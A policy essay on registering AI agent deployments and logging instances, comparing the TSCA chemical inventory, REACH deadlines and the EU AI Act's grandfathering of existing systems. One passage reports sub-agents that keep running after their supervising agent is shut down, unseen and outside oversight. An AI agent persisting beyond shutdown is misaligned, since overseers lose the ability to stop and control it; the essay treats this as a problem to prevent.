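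The idea of identifying instances goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which compares an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. The paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. Its proposed ID has two parts, the first shared by every instance of a system and the second unique to the instance. The ID can contain or link to further information, such as past incidents. If an instance creates others, their IDs link back to it. A session that a user saves and reloads would keep its ID, while a session that splits into two branches would get two new IDs, both linked to the original.

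Agents that work in groups have strengthened the case for instance identifiers. Reid and colleagues (2026) argue that identifiers must distinguish individual instances, not only types or models, so that investigators can separate the actions of otherwise identical agents. If twelve copies of Norvale's agent are collecting quotes and an attacker hijacks one, an identifier for the type would point to all twelve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is less strict and calls for identifiers that attribute actions to "the relevant agent or deployment".

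Most instances of an agent would end before anyone could look them up in a register. A deployment is a better entry because it lasts long enough to look up and has an operator who can be held responsible for it.

### When a changed agent needs a new entry

Deployments last, but they also change. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one until none of the originals remain. An agent can likewise get new weights, new instructions and a new memory, and they doubt that philosophy settles how much change it can survive. A register does not need a philosophical answer. It needs a convention that people can apply consistently, as the 80 per cent rule is for chemicals. (The AI Act's "same type and model" test for systems already on the market needs one too.)

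The substance identity profile suggests a workable rule. Each entry covers one configuration and declares three bounds: who operates the agent, what it is for, and the most it can do without a human's approval.

- If a change stays within the bounds and leaves every filed fact true, the entry stays the same.
- If a change stays within the bounds but makes a filed fact out of date, the operator amends the entry and the register keeps the old version.
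- If a change goes beyond the bounds, or a second configuration starts running alongside the first, the operator files a new entry with a link to the old one.

In the table, Norvale's entry lists the model and tools but not the full text of the instructions.

| Change at Norvale | Decision | What would alter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves to a new version of its model | Amendment | New entry if Norvale widens the agent's powers at the same time |
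| New instructions tell it to prefer suppliers within 200 km | Same entry | New entry if the instructions give it another purpose, such as hiring contractors |
| A payment tool lets it send money to any bank account, where before it could pay only approved suppliers | New entry | Amendment if a human must approve every transfer |
| Norvale copies it for the maintenance department, with a separate budget and settings | New entry | Same entry if the department simply sends requests to the existing agent |
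| It starts twelve sub-agents to collect quotes | Same entry, with twelve logged instances | New entry if a sub-agent has powers its parent lacks, or keeps running after the task |

The decision on model versions is the most debatable. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the identifier whenever the underlying model changes, which is reasonable because a new model may alter an agent's behaviour more than any rewritten instruction. But if each change counted as a new agent, a hypothetical company with 300 deployments that changed their models four times a year would add 1,200 entries a year without using any more agents. Counting this way would also split each agent's history across several entries, though an investigator may need it in one place.

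Amending an entry should still cancel any claim that the old tests apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that deployers attest again when an agent or its model changes, and that developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning. Operators depend on that signal, but Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

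Adding the payment tool requires a new entry even though the €5,000 limit has not changed. An insurer that checked the old entry accepted an agent that could only overspend with known suppliers, and that agent can now send money to a thief. A prominent amendment to the old entry would work almost as well if everyone who relied on it received a warning. A new number is safer because it does not depend on the warning reaching them.

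Operators could try to avoid new entries by declaring very wide bounds from the start. Norvale, for example, might write that its agent "may make any payment". REACH discourages this by requiring evidence for the whole declared range. Under the same rule, Norvale would have to show that it had tested and controlled an agent that could make unlimited payments, so it would probably prefer to declare a narrower range.

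Joint submission could help most with copies of the same agent. The purchasing and maintenance agents need separate entries because their settings will diverge and Norvale can switch off one without the other. They can still share a security test as long as the tested parts match. A vendor with 400 customers could file the common evidence once, like a lead company under REACH, while each customer filed its own permissions and limits. If a customer added a tool, the shared evidence would no longer cover its agent, and the customer would have to supply its own.

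The difficulty with sub-agents is knowing when they have stopped. Reid and colleagues describe cases where someone terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep running, invisible and without oversight. Each of these sub-agents has in effect become an unregistered deployment. The researchers recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and setting time limits as a backup.

### Registering deployments and logging instances

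The table is based on a two-level design. Operators register each deployment, and software automatically logs every instance under an ID that contains the deployment's number. The hinge maker's bank, for example, could trace an order from the instance to the deployment and then to Norvale. Operators would keep the logs, and an authority would ask for them only when it had something to investigate.

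A scenario in *IDs for AI Systems* shows what this would add. A user's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies and has each of them make scam calls. The telephone company records the sub-agents' IDs, and the links between them lead the police to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The user could also run the agents on private hardware and supply no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect calls without them.

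The volume of records is an obvious drawback of logging every instance. If Norvale's agent ran 40 times a day and started twelve sub-agents each time (again invented numbers), the company would log 520 instances a day, or about 190,000 a year, for one entry on the register. An ID and a time take up little space, but a full trace of each run takes far more. Pautsch and colleagues list storage growth and added delay among the effects of their own registry that researchers still need to measure, and logging every instance would presumably be more demanding.

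Logs also contain sensitive information that could be stolen. Chan and colleagues warn that times and activities could reveal who a user is even where the ID does not, and that a government could force a company to hand over the names. Norvale's logs would also contain its suppliers' prices. Keeping the logs with operators avoids storing them all in one place, but leaves the evidence with the party under investigation. A log that can be added to but not altered would help, and *AgentHub* already uses one for changes in an agent's status.

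A determined cheat could also get around the IDs. Impersonation is as much a risk here as with Estonia's agent codes, and Chan and colleagues add that trusting IDs too much could lead to false accusations. Digital signatures can prevent some of this. But Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce one ID per instance without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. Even with an accurate and complete log, investigators may not be able to identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues describe cases where many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, and investigators can attribute it only to the whole group.

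*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still left open where IDs should be mandatory and whether anyone should keep a registry of them. Cost is a reason not to log every instance of every agent. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments and thought IDs were most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. That is a sensible place to draw the line for the second level. Norvale's purchasing agent would need both an entry and instance logs, while an entry could be enough for an agent that only sorts the company's old invoices.

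## Existing chemicals and existing AI systems: how grandfathering works

Norvale's purchasing agent may have been placing orders for years by the time an authority opens a register of agents. Must it then meet the same rules as an agent launched the next day? Grandfathering means letting things already in use continue without meeting the rules for new ones. Congress grandfathered tens of thousands of chemicals through TSCA, and the EU is about to do much the same for some AI systems.

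### How the EPA compiled the TSCA Inventory

TSCA required the EPA to issue reporting rules by June 1977 and to publish a list of existing chemicals by November. The agency missed both deadlines. According to GAO's *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980), an audit for Congress, officials could not decide who should report or whether they were making a simple list or the start of a large database.

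In March 1977, the EPA proposed that companies only identify their chemicals. In August, it proposed that manufacturers also report where they made each chemical and in what quantity. Environmental groups and some federal officials also wanted to know what the chemicals were used for, but the EPA put off asking. Its *General Provisions and Inventory Reporting Requirements* (1977) explains that information about uses mattered for estimating exposure, but collecting it could push the list more than a year past its deadline. That would also have delayed the review of new chemicals, because a chemical counted as new only if it was missing from the list, and there was no list yet.

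The final rules came out on 23 December 1977, and reporting ran from January to May 1978. Manufacturers and importers had to report every substance they had made or imported for commercial purposes since 1 January 1975. Environmental Law Reporter's *First Steps in Implementing the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1978) suggests that this cut-off was chosen because a chemical three years off the market ought to get a fresh look before it comes back. Some 225,000 businesses might have had to report, but the EPA narrowed the rules until it expected reports from about 5,400 firms, which accounted for about 95 per cent of American production. Small manufacturers could leave out their quantities.

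The list appeared in stages. The first edition, on 1 June 1979, had over 43,000 substances. Companies that processed chemicals, or imported them in mixtures, then had 210 days to report anything missing, and a revised edition in July 1980 had 55,103. The EPA puts the 1982 edition at about 62,000. (An older agency web page, EPA's *What is the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory?*, has a question mark after that year, but a notice from the EPA (1986), published only four years after that edition, also gives 1982.)

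If 62,000 is the right total for what companies reported, the first edition had only about 70 per cent of it, even though manufacturers knew what they made and had good reason to want it listed. An agent register based only on vendors' reports would probably miss a larger share. Its designers should plan from the start for a second round in which the companies that use agents report whatever the vendors left out.

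From 19 May 1980, the EPA refused late reports for substances that companies made or imported in bulk, according to Hathaway, Rawson and colleagues in *The TSCA Inventory*. After that, an unlisted chemical counted as new, even if its maker had simply forgotten to report it.

The EPA listed existing chemicals without judging their safety or asking for hazard data. Each listing applied to the substance rather than to the company that had reported it. The Environmental Law Reporter explains that once one manufacturer had reported a solvent, anyone could make it without delay. This applied even to chemicals whose identity was a trade secret. The EPA published only generic names for these, but a company that could show it really intended to make a substance could ask whether it was on the full list.

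### "May present" and "will present"

The EPA began reviewing new chemicals on 1 July 1979, a month after the first edition of the inventory. If it lacked the information to evaluate a new chemical, it could restrict or prohibit manufacture on finding that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. To restrict an existing chemical, it had to find that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk. These were the rules until Congress amended the act in 2016.

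EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that "may" let the agency argue from other chemicals with a similar structure, while "will" required conclusive data on the chemical itself. Suppose an animal study suggested, but didn't prove, that a solvent listed in 1979 damages the liver. The EPA could use the study to restrict a new solvent with a similar structure, while the solvent in the study stayed on sale unrestricted.

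The rules for new and existing chemicals differed slightly less than this suggests. Companies that made existing chemicals still had to report substantial risks, and the EPA could require tests of an existing chemical on a "may present" finding, although manufacture could continue in the meantime. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, points out that a "may present" finding on a new chemical supported only temporary limits, until the missing data arrived. Permanently restricting a new chemical required the same "will present" finding as restricting an existing one. The EPA therefore rarely tried to impose a permanent restriction, and had issued four by the time he wrote, compared with well over 1,000 orders that it had negotiated with companies.

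The EPA had leverage over the maker of a new chemical because the maker had to wait for the agency's review before selling it. A company that wants to start selling will often accept conditions, such as protective equipment for workers, to get through the review. The maker of an existing chemical could keep selling it unless the EPA acted, and to act, the agency had to find the staff, build a case and probably defend it in court.

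Estimates of how often the EPA intervened on new chemicals vary. Denison put it at fewer than 10 per cent of the notices it reviewed. Auer and colleagues, who helped run the programme, put it at over 30 per cent, counting both regulation and required testing. Bergeson and Engler, who practise at a law firm for chemical companies, say that about 24 per cent of new chemicals faced some restriction before 2016. They probably counted different things over different years, and each has a view of the programme to defend. But even the lowest figure is far above anything the EPA managed for existing chemicals. GAO counted three of some 55,000 under control by October 1980. When the agency later tried to ban nearly all products containing asbestos, a court threw out most of the ban.

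### The bias against new chemicals

Chemical companies complained of a "new chemical bias", and the EPA acknowledges on its page that they had a point. The agency might restrict a new chemical while leaving an existing competitor of similar or greater toxicity uncontrolled. A paint manufacturer could use the old one immediately and without conditions, so if the new one was safer, the law discouraged the safer choice. The EPA tried to reduce this bias through voluntary agreements in which companies extended the protections for a new chemical to similar ones already on the market.

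The bias also misled people about which chemicals were safe. On the same page, the EPA warns that people may assume older chemicals are safer than new, regulated ones because the older ones lack controls. According to Bergeson and Engler, many mistook grandfathering for approval, and manufacturing processes and complicated supply chains grew up around the listed chemicals over the following decades. This made grandfathering harder to reverse. Restricting a chemical in 1980 might have inconvenienced a few factories, but by 2010 hundreds of products could depend on it.

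Meanwhile the group of existing chemicals kept growing. By Denison's count, about 22,000 new chemicals had joined the original 62,000. A new chemical joined the TSCA Inventory once its review was over and manufacture had begun, and from then on any company could make it without telling the EPA. Any conditions the EPA set applied only to the company that filed the original notice, unless the EPA wrote a separate rule for everyone else. Denison found that it had written such rules for about 7 per cent of new chemicals. The EPA usually had one chance to review each new chemical, before anyone knew how widely people would use it.

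An agent register that reviewed agents only at launch would have the same weakness, and the weakness would show sooner. An agent that a vendor launches for five customers could have five thousand within months, whereas a chemical's uses may take twenty years to spread.

### Why Congress let existing chemicals stay

Still, the EPA probably could not have reviewed every existing chemical before allowing sales to continue. If TSCA had required this, most of American industry would have had to stop and wait, or the agency would have had to approve chemicals it knew nothing about.

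The EPA had fewer than 50 people working on toxic substances when the act passed. By May 1980 it had 423 of an authorised 510, though it had told the White House budget office that it conservatively estimated needing about 1,500 for 1979. Toxicologists were scarce everywhere. GAO found that in June 1980 the staff were actively reviewing ten existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and that one full assessment could take two years.

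Giving existing chemicals the quicker review that new ones received would not have solved the problem either. Denison puts the rate of that review at about 1,500 chemicals a year, so the EPA would have needed about 41 years to review 62,000 existing chemicals, even if nobody had invented a new one.

There were better arguments for grandfathering existing chemicals than a lack of staff. It is cheaper to stop a harmful chemical before anyone has built a factory to make it, so a small agency does more good by starting with new ones. Other federal programmes already had some authority over existing chemicals. People also had experience of these chemicals, so some knowledge of their dangers "presumably already exists", according to the Environmental Law Reporter, though the long history of PCBs shows how unreliable that presumption could be. Companies would also have been much less willing to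 report their chemicals if they had expected reporting to take them off the market immediately.

I think these arguments are enough to justify letting existing chemicals stay on sale in 1979.

Those reasons do not justify leaving existing chemicals on the list indefinitely with no deadline for producing evidence. Congress could have avoided a sudden halt by setting deadlines some years ahead, as REACH later did. The EPA believed that only a small percentage of the listed chemicals were harmful, but without evidence it could not tell which.

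### Article 111 of the AI Act

The closest AI parallel is in the EU's 2024 AI Act, which puts most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, whose safety may depend on it. Providers must train these systems on data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Norvale's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted its job applicants would.

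These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days before the first date and postponed both. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to systems that are on the market or in service before the relevant date only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date. However, the Act's outright prohibitions still apply to these systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

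The cut-off is tied to the start of the rules, so postponing the rules also enlarged the exempt group. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the cut-off used to be 2 August 2026 for all existing systems. Providers of hiring systems have therefore gained sixteen more months to launch an exempt system, and makers of regulated products have gained two more years. Similarly, under TSCA, a chemical first sold in 1977 counted as existing, although Congress had passed the act in 1976.

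The exemption also covers units that providers have not yet sold. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislature's reasons, which are not binding by themselves but guide courts and authorities. Under recital 39, the exemption depends on when the provider lawfully placed the first unit of a "type and model" on the market. Later units of the same type and model are exempt, with no additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

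The AI Act exempts existing systems without listing them, whereas the EPA exempted existing chemicals under TSCA by putting them on a list. The exemption covers the whole Act, so it appears to include the duty to register in the EU's database of high-risk systems. An authority could know exactly which new hiring systems are on sale in 2029 but have no record of the old ones, which nobody has checked against the same rules.

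### The "loophole" objection

Critics saw the problem while the postponement was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot" (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). He argued that it encourages companies to launch before the rules start, especially if their systems are among the riskiest, which would face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original legislation, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that many high-risk systems would never have to comply.

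The legislature delayed the rules mainly because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time, and keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly (Recital 40). This is a fair reason to start later, since companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist yet. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent exemption, because once the standards exist, providers of old systems can read them as easily as providers of new ones.

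The case for the exemption rests on certainty and cost. appliedAI Institute's *Position on Digital Omnibus March 2026* (2026) argues that providers, especially small ones, would otherwise face disproportionate costs to recertify individual units of systems that were lawfully on the market. It adds that the providers of such products have already shown that they protect health and safety. This argument is persuasive for a medical device that has met its own safety rules, but much less so for recruitment software, which will often have met no comparable rules. The institute also wanted the rule about later units in Article 111 itself, but the legislature left it in the recital.

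Another paragraph of Article 111 shows that the legislature could have set a deadline instead of granting an exemption. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 got four months to comply, until 2 December 2026. Four months would be far too short for a hiring system, because completing a conformity assessment is much harder than marking output. But the 2030 deadline for public authorities suggests that the legislature could have given hiring systems a longer deadline too.

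### Two recruitment agents

Suppose two companies, Tallis and Corrow, develop agents that read job applications, rank the candidates and invite the best to interview. The agents are identical in every way that matters to an applicant, but Corrow launches nine weeks later.

| Date | Event | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | Tallis puts its agent into service at Norvale | The high-risk rules do not apply yet |
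| 2 December 2027 | The rules for hiring systems start | Tallis's agent is exempt |
| 17 January 2028 | Corrow launches its agent | Corrow must comply in full, including the conformity assessment |
| June 2028 | Tallis sells the unchanged agent to 400 more companies | The new sales are exempt too, under recital 39 |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for public authorities' systems arrives | Tallis must comply if it intends the agent for public authorities; otherwise the exemption continues |

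Corrow has to pay for documentation and testing that Tallis can skip, so it will probably charge more or earn less. Its customers may also ask why its agent needs so much paperwork when the established product needs none. This repeats the new chemical bias, including the risk that buyers take the lack of requirements as a sign of safety.

Corrow is worse off than a chemical company would have been in one respect. Under TSCA, Tallis's report would have cleared the substance for everyone, but Recital 39 refers to a type and model, which most naturally means one provider's product. Corrow therefore cannot rely on Tallis's launch date, and it might do better to abandon its own agent and resell Tallis's.

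The word "unit" is also hard to apply to Tallis's agent. It suits a factory-made machine with a serial number, but the agent is software that each customer sets up with its own instructions and access to its own records. If every customer's deployment counts as a unit of the same type and model, a single trial at Norvale could exempt thousands of deployments that differ in what they look for and how much they decide on their own. Many of those deployments would be new systems if customers' settings count as part of the design, and the recital does not settle whether they do.

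Article 111 also does not require Tallis to record its launch with an authority. In 2030, an inspector who wanted to confirm the November date would have to rely on Tallis's contracts and logs, and perhaps on what people at Norvale remember.

### What happens when the model changes

A listed chemical never loses its status by changing, because a different molecule is a different substance, but an agent changes all the time. Suppose Tallis moves its agent to a newer model in September 2028, and the new model ranks some applicants differently. If that is a significant change in design, it ends the agent's exemption after nine months.

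The amending regulation does not define a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. But Tallis's agent is exempt, so it may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case there would be no plan to compare the change with. Recital 39 also leaves it unclear whether a small change ends the exemption, because it first makes the exemption depend on an unchanged design and then provides that a *significant* change ends it.

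On a strict reading, most exemptions for agents would be short, because developers withdraw old model versions and providers that rent them would have to switch to new ones. Vranken's prediction that many systems will never have to comply would then be wrong for most agents, though it could still be right for an older scoring program that nobody updates.

Providers have an incentive to prefer a looser reading, and they will usually decide first. Tallis could describe the new model as routine maintenance, or split one large change into six small ones and call each insignificant. Keller and Heckman's warning about chemical names applies here, since the description a company chooses can determine which rules it has to follow. Without a record of the agent as it stood on 2 December 2027, an authority would find it hard to prove Tallis wrong.

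Tallis could also avoid the question by not updating its agent at all, which may be worse than either of the other possibilities. If it runs the model on its own computers, it could keep the 2027 version for years, including weaknesses that a newer model would fix, because it would lose the exemption by updating. Guidance could help by stating that security fixes do not count as significant changes, but it would not help much where the fix and the new behaviour arrive in the same model.

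The exemption has not started yet, so there is no evidence about which of these will be most common. Unless the guidance is strict, providers will most likely keep updating their systems and calling the updates insignificant, because that is easiest for them and outsiders would not normally see the changes.

A behavioural test would be harder to get around than a description. Tallis could keep a fixed set of, say, 1,000 sample applications and run them through the agent before and after each change. If, hypothetically, 80 candidates moved from the interview list to the rejections, Tallis would find it difficult to call the change insignificant. A change to the agent's purpose, or to what it can do without a human's approval, should count as significant regardless of the test results.

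The comparison needs a starting point, and TSCA handled this better than the AI Act. A chemical company got its exemption by reporting the substance before the list closed. The rules for an agent register could likewise require operators and vendors to file the launch date, model, purpose and permissions of each existing agent by the day the rules start. Any agent not filed by then would be treated as new. Filing would take little work for those who already know what they are running, and the requirement would give the others a good reason to find out.

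## Registering existing things by deadline: the REACH method

Tallis can keep selling its 2027 recruitment agent to private companies indefinitely, because the AI Act sets no date by which an unchanged system must comply. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies could also keep selling the substances they already sold, but they had to file data on each one by its deadline or stop selling it.

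### What REACH replaced

The EU had its own list of existing substances, EINECS (the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances). The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the number at 100,106, all on the market before 1981. From 1993, a separate law made public authorities responsible for assessing the risks of these substances. By 2006, the authorities had started work on 141 of the roughly 2,700 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, according to Concawe (2006), a research body of the European oil industry. They had finished only a fraction of these. At that pace, just starting on all 2,700 would have taken about 250 years.

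The authorities were slow partly because they lacked information. They had to ask companies for data before they could assess a risk or decide what to do about it, according to the European Commission's longer evaluation, published with the 2018 report. The EPA had the same problem under TSCA. In 1999 the EU's Joint Research Centre found that the basic data needed for even a first screening were publicly available for fewer than 20 per cent of chemicals, no better than an American estimate from the 1980s.

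REACH made companies responsible for producing the evidence. Its Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), forbids making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market there without the required registration. A company that supplied no data would eventually have to stop selling, whereas under the old system it could continue while officials looked for data.

The law also ended most of the bias against new chemicals. It required the same data for new and existing substances, and raised the volume at which a new substance needed any data from 10 kilograms a year to one tonne. Existing substances still got more time, to avoid overloading the authorities and companies, according to the law's preamble, which reachonline.eu's *phase-in substances* reproduces.

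### Pre-registration

To use the later deadlines, a company had to pre-register its substances between 1 June and 1 December 2008. A company that did not pre-register a substance had to submit a full dossier before it could continue making or importing it (ECHA, *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline*, 2008).

A week later the total had reached 2.6 million. ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January* (2008) calls this more than 20 times the expected volume. The magazine Chemistry World gives the Commission's forecast as 180,000 to 200,000, which would make the total 13 or 14 times the forecast. By either figure, the forecast was far too low, and most of the information arrived at the end. ECHA drew up a plan to accept files by email in case its computer system could not handle the load.

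Companies made many of these filings only as insurance. They lost little by pre-registering a substance they might never sell, but they might have to halt production if they left out one they needed. Two companies pre-registered the entire EU inventory, according to the trade magazine Cosmetics & Toiletries. ECHA asked companies to list only what they meant to register and to limit each bulk file to 10,000 substances. It also had to point out that they could not lawfully sell a pre-registration.

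The excess filings caused trouble because pre-registration was also meant to bring together companies with the same substance. Each group formed a Substance Information Exchange Forum, where members had to share existing studies and their costs, and agree on who would carry out any missing tests. A forum is hard to run when many of its members have no plans to register.

After some cleaning, the pre-registration list held about 143,000 substances from 65,000 companies, and ECHA did not expect companies to register them all, according to the European Rubber Journal's *ECHA updates list of pre-registered substances*. Companies eventually registered about 15 per cent of that number, so pre-registration was a poor guide to what was on the market. In November 2011, ECHA started asking companies which substances they intended to register by the 2013 deadline. Excluding those they had since registered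 or dropped, companies named 3,103 substances. ECHA received registrations for 2,170 of these and for another 828 that no company had named.

### Three deadlines

Article 23 of the *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets registration deadlines by how much of a substance each manufacturer or importer handles in a year. Some hazardous substances had to be registered by the first deadline even in smaller quantities.

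| Deadline | Existing substances due, by quantity per company per year | Estimated cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if already classified as very toxic to aquatic life with lasting effects; one tonne or more if already classified in the top two categories for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | €2.1 billion |
| 1 June 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | €459 million |
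| 1 June 2018 | One tonne or more | Up to €1.4 billion, forecast before the deadline |

By the end, ECHA had 88,319 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to *Registration post 2018*, workshop slides by ECHA scientist Braunschweiler (2018). The registrations came from 13,620 companies, according to the Irish regulator's *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*. ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reports that ECHA had expected about 90,000 registrations and 30,000 substances. The number of registrations was close to that forecast, but the number of substances was about 8,400 below it. A European Commission white paper (2001) had also forecast 30,000 substances, with 10,000 above 10 tonnes a year and 20,000 between one and 10 tonnes. Perhaps the forecast was too high, but some companies may also have withdrawn products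 or failed to register them, and the total doesn't show how many did.

The costs in the table come from the Commission's evaluation and are rough. The €2.1 billion figure comes from an industry survey with a range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and the 2013 figure relies on only 86 survey responses. Together the first two deadlines cost between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion. The lower total leaves out what companies paid each other for data, since one company's cost was another's income, and is about 35 per cent more than the €1.7 billion the Commission had predicted. Registration for the 2013 deadline cost an average of about €153,000 per substance. Arkema, a French chemical company, spent about €65 million registering 425 substances between 2008 and 2018.

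### Why REACH counted tonnes

Regulators wanted to deal first with the substances that reached the most people and rivers, but nobody had measured exposure to most substances. Companies knew how many tonnes they made, and those figures were easy to check against invoices and customs records. A company selling thousands of tonnes could also better afford the tests. The Commission concluded in 2018 that setting deadlines by tonnage had been proportionate for substances already on the market.

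Tonnage can still be badly wrong about exposure. A factory may make 5,000 tonnes of an intermediate, a substance that it then turns into something else, without much of it leaving the pipes. Ten tonnes of a solvent in a household spray may reach far more lungs. (Substances below one tonne a year escaped registration altogether.)

The hazard triggers corrected some of this, but only for hazards that regulators already knew about. If a substance caused cancer but nobody had studied it yet, a company selling five tonnes a year did not have to register it until 2018. The least-studied substances could therefore be registered last, even though registration was supposed to reveal such dangers.

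Counting tonnage by company also distorted the order of registration. If twelve importers each brought 90 tonnes of the same dye into Europe every year, their combined imports would be 1,080 tonnes, but none would have had to register until 2018. A single company importing that much would have had to register by 2010.

### What eleven years achieved

REACH set the deadlines for evidence that TSCA lacked. The Commission found that companies completed their dossiers on time and without major disruption of the market. REACH produced the world's largest database on chemicals and left no class of old substances permanently exempt, at least above one tonne. Companies still file about 3,800 initial registrations a year, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*. They no longer get extra time for old substances.

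The REACH method had serious drawbacks. From June 2007 to May 2018, a company could sell 99 tonnes a year of an unstudied substance without filing a dossier, and a worker could have spent a quarter of a career handling it in that time. In one survey, nearly a third of companies reported being affected by a supplier's withdrawal of a substance because of registration costs. Some of those substances may have been dangerous, but others were probably just unprofitable. The Commission estimated that the health and environmental benefits could reach €100 billion over 25 to 30 years, but conceded that it could not yet measure them.

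The deadlines also rewarded companies more for filing on time than for filing well. A company that submitted a flawless dossier a day late had to stop selling the substance until it was registered. A company that submitted a poor dossier on time could keep selling, provided every required field was filled in. It might never hear from ECHA again, because the agency had to examine only 5 per cent of dossiers in each tonnage band, and an examination took 461 days on average. ChemistryViews reported that 69 per cent of the 1,130 high-tonnage dossiers examined by the end of 2013 fell short, though ECHA had picked some of them because it already had concerns.

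For the last deadline, ECHA gave extra time to some companies that did not yet have all the required data. *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (ECHA, 2018) records 33,363 dossiers submitted on time, of which the agency had rejected about 1 per cent by the end of August. ECHA also accepted 562 requests from companies to file the data they had and submit the rest later. This exception seems sensible, since it was small, companies had to ask for it, and ECHA knew exactly which data were missing.

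Even with these faults, the method is much better than a permanent exemption. Even a poor dossier identifies a company that is responsible for it, and ECHA can demand the missing data.

### When the deadline keeps moving

Britain shows how the method can fail. After leaving the EU, it set up its own version of REACH and recognised British companies' existing EU registrations, on the understanding that they would send full data to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later. The government postponed the deadlines in 2020 and again in 2023. In July 2026, *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) moved them from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

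The minister, Emma Hardy, told a parliamentary committee that keeping the old dates would expose industry to an estimated £2 billion in costs. Her department was preparing a lighter system that should cut the one-off costs by about 70 per cent, but it would not be ready in time. All three parties that spoke supported the delay, and the committee finished in 18 minutes, according to Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

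According to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, most of the dossiers filed by the end of 2025 "contained little data". The harm is probably limited. Andrew Cooper, a Labour member of the committee, pointed out that companies had already registered the vast majority of these substances with the EU and had established ways of managing the risks. But a company that bought its data early, to be ready for 2026, may have paid for studies that its slower competitors will never need, and will presumably wait next time.

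Both this delay and the postponement of the AI Act happened because governments set a deadline before settling what companies would have to do to meet it. An authority planning a register of agents should publish the final form before starting the registration period.

### A phase-in for agents

Agents need a much faster schedule than chemicals. An operator can fill in most of an entry from the agent's own settings, without waiting for a two-year animal study. Few of the original agents would still exist after eleven years. The periods below are guesses that a pilot should test.

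From the day the rules start, any new deployment needs a full entry before it launches. Operators get eight weeks to provisionally list every existing deployment in scope. Each listing contains the short filing proposed for Tallis's agent (launch date, model, purpose and permissions), plus the name of someone who can switch the agent off. The authority should publish the form at least six months before the rules start, because many operators will have to search for their agents before they can list them.

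Eight weeks is short enough to list the agents in use before the list goes out of date. Operators will make mistakes at that speed, so they should be able to correct an entry without penalty until the full version is due.

Without some safeguard, operators would over-file as chemical companies did. Norvale might list thirty agents it was only thinking of building, in case they later counted as new. The authority should therefore ask operators for evidence that each deployment ran in the past month, such as the credential it used and the date of its last action. An operator would have no log for an agent that has never run, whereas a company can pre-register a chemical it has never made. The authority could also give operators different closing dates within the eight weeks, so that they don't all file on the last night.

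Full entries would then follow, tier by tier. The number of actions an agent takes is the nearest equivalent to tonnage, but it would be even more misleading, so these tiers use permissions, autonomy and the number of people affected. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Tier | A deployment belongs here if | Full entry due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can, without a human approving each case, spend more than €10,000 a day, control physical equipment, or decide who gets a job, credit, medical treatment or benefits; *or* it acts on the affairs of more than 100,000 people a year | After 4 months |
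| 2 | It can do any of the things listed in tier 1, but a human approves each case; *or* it can, without approval, spend smaller sums, change other people's records or send messages outside the organisation | After 9 months |
| 3 | It is in scope but meets none of these tests | After 18 months |

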